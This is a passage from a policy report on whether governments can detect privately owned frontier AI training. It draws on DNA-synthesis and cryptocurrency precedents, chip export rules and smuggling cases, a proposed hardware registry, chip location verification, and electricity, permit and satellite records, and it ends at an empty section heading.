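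A person looking for dangerous DNA may therefore find it easier to shop around than to buy a machine. Today's machines are also quite limited. The Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* gives the example of using a machine that makes pieces of up to 120 letters to build a virus with a genome of 12,000 letters. The user would need at least 100 pieces, which would be very difficult to assemble. Doing without a supplier is still hard for this purpose, so DNA synthesis is not yet a serious test of the prediction. The Institute expects faster chemistry and better automation to improve the machines.

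### Cryptocurrency without an exchange

Doing without an intermediary is far easier in cryptocurrency. A public ledger records who owns each coin, and anyone with the coin's secret key can transfer it. Many people leave their keys with an exchange, a company that trades coins for ordinary money and checks its customers much as a bank does. Others keep their keys in a self-hosted wallet, which JD Supra describes as sitting on the user's own device or offline. The wallet software is often free, and two people who use it can pay each other without going through a company.

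The US Treasury tried to close this gap in December 2020. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) proposed new rules for banks and money services businesses, including exchanges, whose customers dealt with self-hosted wallets. These businesses would have had to report transactions above $10,000, and to keep records and verify the customer's identity for transactions above $3,000, as Schulte Roth & Zabel's *FinCEN Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and FAQs* (2020) explains. The rules would also have covered some wallets hosted abroad.

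FinCEN's proposal concentrated on money entering or leaving exchanges, which most users would eventually go through if they wanted dollars. It proposed no duties for owners of self-hosted wallets or developers of wallet software, and FinCEN accepted that it could not watch payments between two self-hosted wallets.

The proposal came a month before a change of administration and gave the public only 15 days to comment. FinCEN argued that it did not need to invite comments at all, partly because of national security concerns, according to Reed Smith (2020). The cryptocurrency industry objected strongly, and FinCEN reopened the comment period in January 2021, according to the Federal Register. Critics called the rule unworkable, Ostroff (2024) notes. An exchange can easily identify its own customer, but it has no relationship with the owner of the wallet at the other end of a transaction.

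The Treasury left the proposal pending for more than three years and then withdrew it, so no final rule took effect. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* gives April 12, 2024 as the official withdrawal date, although the news spread only in August, when the decision appeared in the Federal Register.

The EU did pass a rule of this type in 2023. For transfers above €1,000, its regulation on transfers of funds requires crypto exchanges to check whether their customer controls the self-hosted wallet involved. This is less demanding than identifying a stranger, and an exchange can comply by asking the customer to sign a message with the wallet's key.

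International standards take the same general approach. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, places duties mainly on intermediaries and leaves out individuals who pay each other directly. In 2021 it asked seven blockchain analysis companies how much money moved without an intermediary. Their estimates differed too widely for it to reach a conclusion, even though the payments were all recorded on a public ledger.

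### A duty on whoever does it

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls a list of organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. It also covers some of their DNA, including viral genomes that a laboratory could readily turn into working virus. Epstein and colleagues explain that anyone who produces, possesses, transfers or uses listed material needs the government's authorization. A laboratory that makes such DNA on its own synthesizer needs the same authorization as one that buys it.

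Congress went further for smallpox in 2004, when it made producing the virus without authorization a crime that carries at least 25 years in prison, even if the maker never releases it.

These rules still apply when work moves in-house because they cover the material itself. But they work best on people who intend to comply. An authorized laboratory can lose its registration, and inspectors know where it is. A secret laboratory has no registration, and the government has to find it some other way. Supplier screening helps with this, and HHS said a main goal of its guidance was to prevent people from evading the select agent rules. Kraakman likewise saw third-party liability as usually a supplement to direct enforcement.

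A list can also cover too little or too much. The fragments in the 2024 influenza test were not identical to any regulated pathogen's DNA, so Esvelt and his co-authors have since proposed regulating such fragments as select agents too. The smallpox law covers viruses that share more than 85 percent of smallpox's gene sequence, which might include the harmless virus used in the vaccine. A government advisory board recommended repealing the law in 2006.

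### Three responses

The table sets out what regulators did in each field.

| Response | DNA synthesis | Cryptocurrency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the sale of the device | Manufacturers check buyers, and the machine checks sequences | Hardly possible, since anyone can copy wallet software | Devices already sold, and resale |
| Watch the remaining points of contact | Sales of chemicals that only the manufacturer supplies | Transfers between exchanges and self-hosted wallets | Works only while the user needs the contact |
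| Regulate the user directly | Authorization to make or hold listed DNA | Sanctions and tax laws bind wallet owners | Hard to enforce against people who hide |

Governments can combine these approaches, and the HHS guidance came close to doing so. Under it, a synthesizer manufacturer would have checked the institution, the institution would have checked its staff, and the machine would have checked each sequence. Abbott and colleagues discuss such chains of intermediaries in general. A chain gives a wrongdoer more people to deceive, but each link depends on the one before it, and this chain breaks if an institution sells its old synthesizer without telling anyone.

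How a government enforces a response matters as much as the response itself. The United States used research grants to influence DNA buyers because it could do so without a new law, but relying on grants also let one president undo another's policy within days of the start date. Mehta and Hopkins see another advantage in the size of the American market, which makes up roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers that want those customers have a reason to screen orders, and several large Chinese companies already say they do.

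Industry support also helped. Many DNA suppliers wanted binding rules, partly because a disaster traced to a mail-order gene would hurt them all and partly because careful suppliers lose money to careless ones. Cryptocurrency companies saw the wallet rule as a cost with no such benefit. In 2024, American cloud companies reacted more like the cryptocurrency companies, though most of their objections concerned small customers.

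### How well the comparisons fit

Frontier training differs most from cryptocurrency in who can avoid screening by leaving the provider. Anyone with a phone can set up a wallet, so a rule for exchanges loses both small and large users. Owning enough hardware for a frontier run costs billions of dollars, and the few companies that can afford it are the ones a rule on frontier training is meant to cover. Cloud screening could therefore miss most frontier runs even if almost all cloud customers stayed.

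The same cost makes direct regulation much more practical. A government can't visit every wallet owner and may not know who has a synthesizer, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they need enormous buildings to do it. Like the laboratories that work with select agents, they are few enough to register and inspect. A frontier site is harder to hide than a laboratory, though a government still has to learn what happens inside.

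Built-in checks transfer less well to AI chips. A synthesizer can compare a sequence with a list of dangerous ones before making anything, because the danger lies largely in the sequence. An AI chip has no comparable list to check against, because no single multiplication it performs shows whether the finished model will help someone build a weapon. The chip or its seller might still establish who is using it and how much computing they do.

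AI chips have no equivalent of the synthesizer's chemicals either. A running cluster needs electricity, spare parts and software updates. Of these, only electricity would stop the machines at once if cut off, and the chip's manufacturer does not supply it.

Machines already in use are a smaller problem for AI than for synthesizers in one way. A synthesizer that can make a dangerous sequence today will still be able to make it in ten years. At their recent rate of growth, frontier training runs would be 25 times larger in two years, and developers would have to buy many more chips to keep up. A rule on sales would cover those purchases. It would not cover someone who repeats today's largest runs on chips bought before the rule, and the existence of larger runs would not make those runs any safer.

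Regulators would also have less time to act. The first binding policy on synthesizer owners' purchases came 19 years after the 2007 report on those owners, and the delay was fairly harmless because the machines were limited. xAI moved from rented chips to its own in less than a year.

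## Could sellers of AI computing systems screen their buyers?

Sellers could probably identify nearly every large buyer of AI chips at the time of sale, but smuggling cases since 2024 show how easily they lose track of the machines afterward. US export rules already make sellers check foreign buyers but require almost nothing for domestic sales, so screening developers that buy their own hardware would probably need a new law.

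### What each seller learns

An Nvidia accelerator usually passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces it. A packaging company may then join the chip to its memory and connectors. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro builds it into a machine and sells the machine directly or through a distributor. An installer then connects the machine at the buyer's site.

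| Company | What it normally learns | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The designer, the chip's size and the number produced | Who will use the finished chips |
| Chip designer | Server makers' orders and the plans of the largest final customers | Who the smaller customers are |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address and how the machines will be networked | Whether the buyer is a front for someone else |
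| Distributor | The buyer's name and means of payment | Where the machines go next |
| Installer | The site and the number of machines running there | Who owns the buyer |
| Maker of complete systems | Most of the above, plus later faults and upgrades | What the customer is training |

A company that makes, installs and services complete specialized systems, as Cerebras does, can learn much more about its customers' use of the machines than a distributor of ordinary servers can. Its engineers visit the site to install the machines and return when something breaks. The customer also depends on the maker for software, because few other people know how to run such a machine. If 50 machines were moved out of the building, the maker would probably notice within months because the service calls would stop. However, it could not measure a training run as a cloud company can unless the machines sent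 it usage data. It would also learn less once the customer had trained its own technicians.

### What export rules ask of sellers

An American exporter has to establish what it is selling, where the product is going, who will use it and for what. The exporter can't ship without a license if it knows the real user or use requires one. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 cloud proposal, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

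BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should prompt an exporter to stop and ask questions. Some old, simple ones are a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, an offer of cash for an expensive item, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. Another is a buyer who turns down routine installation, training or maintenance. Refusing these services might mean little for a standard GPU server, which many companies can run themselves, but it would be very strange for a machine that only its maker understands. BIS added red flags for foundries in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and eight more for exporters in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

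The seller also has to check who owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, explains that the license requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer's parent company is located, so a seller in California has to find out whether a customer in Dubai belongs to a group based in China. BIS can send the seller an "is informed" letter to tell it that sales to a particular customer need a license. Without such a letter, the seller has to judge for itself whether to give up the sale.

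### Checking a foundry's customers

Screening is harder for a foundry, because it may receive a design from a company it barely knows. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that foundries' exports to designers outside China had let Huawei obtain millions of advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data center chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

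- A designer that BIS has approved, or that the rule treats as authorized, attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies its transistor count.
- An approved packaging company verifies the count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. The count works because the packager can check it without trusting the designer or knowing what the chip is for. It is less useful for unusual hardware, since a photonic or analog chip made with an older process would not trigger the presumption.

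In the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS reduced these options for designers in countries where AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized. A new company in Malaysia with a Chinese parent would therefore find it harder to use a packager's transistor count to get chips made. Designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline in April. Those that apply can count as authorized for 180 days.

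The rule is meant to keep chips from reaching China. The government doesn't learn from the rule how many accelerators an approved American designer has ordered for itself, or where the designer will install them.

### A sale within the United States

If a laboratory in Texas buys 40,000 GPUs from an American server maker and installs them in its own building, the seller needs no export license because nothing leaves the country. Export rules also don't require the seller to get a statement of how the GPUs will be used, report the sale or count the GPUs the laboratory already owns.

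A few general prohibitions still apply. The seller can't deal with people under US sanctions, and it can't sell if it knows the buyer plans to export the machines illegally. A careful seller will therefore check names against government lists and look for signs of smuggling. But if a laboratory openly plans to train a frontier model in Texas, the seller has nothing to report.

Smugglers have exploited this difference. In a case described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, four people living in the United States face charges of sending Nvidia GPUs to China. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A real estate company buying data center GPUs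 is suspicious, and a seller that had to record the buyer's line of business would very likely have noticed.

### How sellers' checks have performed

The table lists five of the larger or better-documented cases. Most of the figures are allegations.

| Case | Quantity | Method | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | Southeast Asian front buyer, false records, dummy servers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
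| California company owner | Over $300 million of servers | Exports to China without a license | Arrest |
| Houston | At least $160 million of GPUs exported or prepared for export | False labels applied in a US warehouse | Guilty pleas by a company and its owner |
| Tampa | 400 older A100 GPUs exported, and newer ones ordered | Purchases through a sham real estate company | Four people charged |
| Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Diversion after sale | Nine people indicted |

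The Super Micro case is the most informative because the seller did check on its buyer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company ordered the servers, claimed to be their final user, and had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team came to inspect the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera filmed a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

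Two of the three defendants worked for the manufacturer, one of them as a co-founder and board member. A compliance team can't easily screen a customer when senior colleagues are helping that customer lie. Kraakman wrote that a gatekeeper may have too little reason to step in. The problem here is worse, because people inside the gatekeeper allegedly had a strong reason to help the customer. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

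The amounts are large enough to matter for frontier training. If a server with eight GPUs cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs. Training Grok 4 used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. But it isn't clear how many of the servers reached China or whether they went to one user.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, raise doubts about screening by sellers further up the supply chain. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia says it acted voluntarily and never received an "is informed" letter. But House Republicans say Jensen Huang either could not recall or did not know what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law. *Jensen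 Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

These cases can't show how often sellers' checks fail, because nobody knows how many smugglers gave up after a seller asked questions or how many were never caught. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from reported deals and other market evidence. The Super Micro allegations, which became public later, make the low end look unlikely.

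A domestic duty would be easier to carry out in one respect, because an American laboratory building a large site, unlike a smuggler, usually has no reason to hide where the machines end up. The same weaknesses would reappear with any developer that did want to hide this.

### An earlier attempt with supercomputers

In the 1980s the US government worried that foreign buyers would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons. It made exporters agree to safeguard plans, which could limit who used a machine, require logs of the work it did and allow inspections. Under the strictest plans the supplier kept its own staff at the site. India, which wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast monsoons, got a smaller model than it had asked for, with strict limits on its use.

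This monitoring of supercomputers was closer to cloud screening than anything sellers of AI chips do now, because someone from outside observed the machine in use. It was practical because there were few supercomputers, each cost millions of dollars, and the maker had to service them anyway. A maker of complete AI systems might be able to monitor its largest customers' machines in a similar way.

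In 1996 the government relaxed the rules so that exporters could ship many computers to countries such as Russia and China without a license if they themselves judged the user to be civilian. That same year, an IBM subsidiary and Silicon Graphics each sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Both sellers were large, experienced companies, and the laboratories were well known. IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

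Congress then required exporters to give notice before selling faster machines to these countries, and told the Commerce Department to visit every such machine after delivery. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1999 that officials had visited only about a quarter of the 390 machines exported in fiscal year 1998. China's reluctance to allow visits was one reason. The auditors also pointed out that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what people were using it for.

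Meanwhile, ordinary servers became as fast as the machines the rules were written for. The licensing threshold for civilian users in these countries rose from 7,000 million operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002. Any threshold for AI chips would need similar revision, probably more often.

### What a domestic duty could look like

A domestic rule could require sellers to identify buyers and report sales to a government registry, which would add up what each buyer owns. The registry is essential because a laboratory can buy from several sellers, none of which sees the laboratory's total purchases.

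The threshold for closer attention could start from the size of a training run. One H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 1.26 × 10²² in a year. The number needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time is:

10²⁶ / (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 7,900 H100s, or about 125 million TPP

A buyer would reach 125 million TPP with about 2,100 GB300 GPUs, or 29 racks, costing roughly $165 million. Few buyers spend that much, so investigating each one properly would be affordable. Because TPP overstates the GB300's training speed, 2,100 of them would need about a year and a half to reach 10²⁶ operations.

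For the registry to add up sales correctly, sellers would have to report much smaller sales too. They could, for example, report any buyer who took more than 4 million TPP in a year, about 250 H100s or slightly less than one GB300 rack. The report could include the buyer's beneficial owners, the delivery address, the chips' serial numbers and the type of network connecting them. Sellers should also report whether the buyer will use the machines itself, rent them out or lease them to someone else. Otherwise, a financing company that buys chips for a laboratory would appear in the registry as their user.

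Export law already includes parts of this. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient each calendar year without a license, so they would have had to keep a running total. The rule also created an exception for chip manufacturing, which BIS kept when it rescinded most of the rule. Companies using the exception must account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update their records at least every six months. Companies that already track their machines for insurance and repairs could keep similar records for large domestic clusters with little extra work.

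### Small lots and used machines

A developer trying to avoid the registry could buy through many shell companies. It would need about 600 purchases to collect 40,000 GB300-class GPUs, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, while keeping each purchase below 4 million TPP. It would also have to buy small servers instead of full racks, and the slower links between them would make training less efficient. But if each shell company bought from 20 distributors, 30 shell companies would be enough.

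The registry could counter this by collecting the serial number of every data center accelerator sold, however small the order. Makers already assign these numbers and use them for warranties. Analysts could then look for shell companies with the same owner, delivery address or installer. The registry would also receive far more information about harmless buyers, such as universities, which may be a reason to leave their names with the seller unless the registry asks for them.

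Resale is harder to screen. A laboratory might sell its three-year-old H100s to a broker, who resells them in batches to people the laboratory has never met. The law could treat a large accelerator somewhat like a car, requiring the owner to file a notice when they sell it and holding them responsible for it until they do. Makers could help by honoring warranties and providing support only for the registered owner. That would work better for specialized systems than for GPUs, which many companies can repair without Nvidia.

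Lenders would need to file notices too, because they may have to sell tens of thousands of an AI company's chips at once if it fails. The registry would also start out missing the millions of accelerators already in use, so owners above the threshold would have to declare what they have, with old sales records as a partial check.

### Start-ups, and companies that sell to nobody

A start-up that has just built its first working machine is unlikely to have a compliance department. It may also badly need its first big order, and a buyer with something to hide could take advantage of that. The government could reduce the start-up's work by having the registry check buyers. A large buyer would register once and receive a number, and the start-up would only have to confirm the number and record the delivery. This would also remove much of the seller's discretion, which seems wise after the Super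 Micro case.

The start-up would still have to state how much computing its machine provides, and the registry would need a better measure than TPP for photonic and analog chips. Early customers are often research centers buying one or two machines, and a simple exemption for them would do little harm.

Seller screening is harder to apply to Google, which installs most of its TPUs in its own data centers, so those chips involve no sale of a finished accelerator to report. OpenAI could be in the same position with its own chip. A rule that applied only to sellers would therefore cover a mid-sized laboratory buying GPUs but miss some of the world's largest developers.

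Companies that design their own AI chips still depend on suppliers. A foundry makes the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that most accelerators need. The government could require these companies to register the chips they install for themselves, then compare the total with what the foundry and memory makers supplied. The comparison would be rough because some chips fail testing and others sit in storage, but a company could not easily hide half its accelerators.

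American law can't simply order a Taiwanese foundry to report the chips it sells to an American company. The United States could make reporting a condition of importing them, or require the American designer to report instead. A chip that used no high-bandwidth memory would also escape the second count, though the foundry would still know how many it had made.

### Keeping the record true

A registry describes the day of the sale, and after that it depends on owners telling the truth. Inspectors can check it cheaply if they choose machines at random. If an owner has secretly moved a share f of its chips, the chance that a random check of n chips finds at least one missing is:

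1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were gone, an inspector who checked 30 would discover the problem about 96 percent of the time. But the Super Micro auditors counted serial numbers on machines that allegedly did not work, so an inspector would have to turn each machine on and verify the chip's identity, for instance by having it sign a message with a secret key built into it.

Location verification applies the same idea from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time t for the round trip, in milliseconds, limits how far away the chip can be:

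distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometers

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of it. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond over fiber. A dummy server could not respond at all. The owner can delay a real chip's response to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts its key.

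Congress is considering requiring something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. As of mid-November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, whose final text was expected in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they put nothing in writing.

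The bill would let the Department choose among signals from the chip, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random or short-notice ones, which gives owners time to prepare. The dummy servers staged before a government visit suggest this criticism is right. Companies' own statements are another option, but the false records in the same case show that these can prove little by themselves.

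The bill would not cover chips that stay in the United States. Congress could extend it, but the location of a domestic laboratory's chips is rarely in doubt. Regular signals from 40,000 chips in Texas would confirm that the registry was up to date, but not whether the chips were training a model or who was directing the work. A missing signal would be hard to interpret, because a chip may be broken, in storage or cut off from the internet to protect a model from thieves. A laboratory might reasonably prefer an inspector's visit to a permanent outside connection, especially if the company receiving the signals also sold chips to the laboratory's competitors.

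## Can electricity, grid and permit records reveal a private training site?

Electricity, grid and permit records can usually reveal that someone is building or running a large data center, but they rarely show whether anyone is training a frontier model there. A developer that owns its chips and building has no cloud provider or landlord, but it still needs power, cooling and permission to build, so it has to give information to a utility and several government offices. The public can see only part of that information.

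### What each record contains

The table describes common practice in the United States, which varies by state and utility.

| Record | Who holds it | Is it public? | When it appears | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Utility or regional grid operator | Usually only in totals | Often years before the site opens | The applicant, often a property developer |
| Utility contract | Utility, sometimes also its state regulator | Often confidential or redacted | Usually before the utility builds new equipment | The customer that pays the bill |
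| Air permit | State or local air regulator | Usually | Normally before the generators arrive | The generators' owner or operator |
| Building permit | City or county | Usually | Shortly before construction | The owner and contractor |
| Water permit or supply agreement | Water utility or state agency | Often | Before or during construction | The applicant |
| Land deed | County | Yes | When the land changes hands | The buyer, which may be a shell company |
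| Tax agreement | Local or state government | Usually, once approved | Often before construction | The company getting the tax break |

A connection request is the earliest record but the least reliable. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, so a request shows only that someone is considering a site. A signed contract is better evidence because the customer usually has to commit money.

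Some utilities reveal more than others. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city-owned utility, announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used that announcement to check its satellite observations.

Air permits are often the most informative public record. A data center normally needs one because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, which together can often carry the site's peak load. The largest sites increasingly have backup capacity much lower than their peak load, so an estimate of their power based on the permit alone could be too low. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

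Building permits help date construction. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* used city permits to show that Meta began five tent-like data center buildings in New Albany, Ohio, between April and June 2026. Satellite images show all five are already standing, whereas the first five buildings at the site took two to three years each. If other developers build this fast, a permit will give the government much less warning than it used to.

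A land deed may show only that an unfamiliar company bought a field. A tax agreement is usually more helpful, because a company that wants a tax break has to describe what it will build. Epoch AI used one to study a data center that Crusoe is developing in Goodnight, Texas.

### Thresholds for large electricity users

The United States has no comprehensive public register of data centers. Legislators and regulators have set size thresholds for other purposes, mainly to protect the grid, limit pollution or save energy.

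A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, sets grid connection standards for new customers that want 75 megawatts or more at one site. They must tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state and give details of any large backup generators. The law does not require them to say what they will use their computers for.

In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. The proposal also doesn't address computing. Federal air law bases permit requirements on emissions rather than megawatts. A site generally needs a federal operating permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of a common pollutant, but a company can often stay below that threshold by agreeing to limit its generators' hours. The site may still need a state permit.

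The European Union comes closer to a disclosure rule. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year. The reports identify the owner, operator and location, but the public sees mainly national and EU totals. As DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* indicates, the Commission wants to know how efficiently sites use energy and water, but it does not ask them to list training runs.

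### How much training a site's power allows

OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and housed an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so each needed about:

1,900,000 kW / 1,740,000 ≈ 1.1 kW

At that rate, 100 megawatts supports about 90,000 H100e. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that during training, the site performs:

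90,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ / (3.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

The site would therefore take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, the interim threshold in the Biden order. With hardware ten times as efficient, a 10-megawatt site could do the same. The table applies this calculation to several site sizes that matter in law or for detection.

| Site's power | Why this size matters | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP today | With hardware ten times as efficient |
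|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Texas standards for large loads | 43 days | 4 days |
| 20 MW | Proposed federal connection rules | 5 months | 16 days |
| 10 MW | Satellites become less reliable below this | 11 months | 32 days |
| 0.5 MW | EU reporting | 18 years | 21 months |

The EU counts only the power of the computing equipment, so a site exactly at its threshold would be slightly faster than the table suggests.

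A patient developer could already train a model of this size without reaching the Texas threshold or the proposed federal one. More efficient hardware would let the developer finish much sooner. Grid planners would have no reason to lower their thresholds in response, because a 10-megawatt load affects the grid the same way however much computing it does.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about five years, though a new type of chip could bring it sooner.

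Frontier training runs have grown much faster than hardware efficiency, so the newest models need more power to train than earlier ones did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site used by Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 is second with about 946 megawatts. More efficient hardware would therefore help someone hide a repeat of an older run long before it helped them hide a frontier run.

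### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI usually hears about a site from the news, a company announcement or social media, and then looks for it in satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

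From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which connects the site to the grid. It then estimates the power of the computing equipment, or IT power, from the cooling:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

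Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

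Using several independent records reduces this risk. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures for the total power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

Company statements need checking too. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. FAS examined a satellite image from earlier that month and found that the builders had not finished the foundations.

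To estimate computing power, Epoch AI also needs to know which chips a site contains. If it can't find a source for this, it infers the chips from what the owner was buying at the time. If a shell company hid the real owner, an analyst would therefore have to guess the chips, and a wrong guess could put the estimate off by a factor of nearly two.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent. Its data center hub lists 99 sites totaling 20.4 gigawatts. The remaining computing may be missing because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, rather than because it is secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount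 of computing.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first large data center, now called Colossus 1, at a press conference in June 2024. Local officials had been negotiating privately with the company for months, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC represents community groups in legal disputes over the site, so it is not neutral, but other evidence supports the main facts.

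xAI soon began installing gas turbines to generate its own electricity. On August 1, 2024, SELC asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. The county maintained that temporary turbines didn't need a permit, and Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) confirmed that they were running without one. Someone who relied on air permits would have missed a power plant that local people could see for themselves.

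In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC had the site photographed from an airplane in April and counted 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed heat from more than 30. The county approved 15 turbines in July, after xAI had removed the others. FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

FAS also used the images to study the site's grid connection. The utility had identified two substations, one supplying 8 megawatts and the other planned for 150. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, and the utility's statements later confirmed its size. Epoch AI calculated 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site from its cooling equipment, compared with a published figure of 300.

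The records for Colossus 2 are spread over two states because the data center is in Memphis, but much of its power comes from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* cites Epoch AI's suggestion that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate, bought the Southaven site in July 2025, so searching land records for xAI's name would not have found the purchase.

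According to SELC, the first public sign of unpermitted turbines there came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about noise. xAI applied for a permit for 41 turbines in January 2026 and received it in March. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act in April, and a federal judge has refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

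In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits, which should make future air records more complete. But the chamber of commerce had announced both data centers, so the case shows how outsiders can measure a known site when the paperwork is missing. It offers less evidence of how they would find a site that its owner kept quiet.

### What can keep a site out of view

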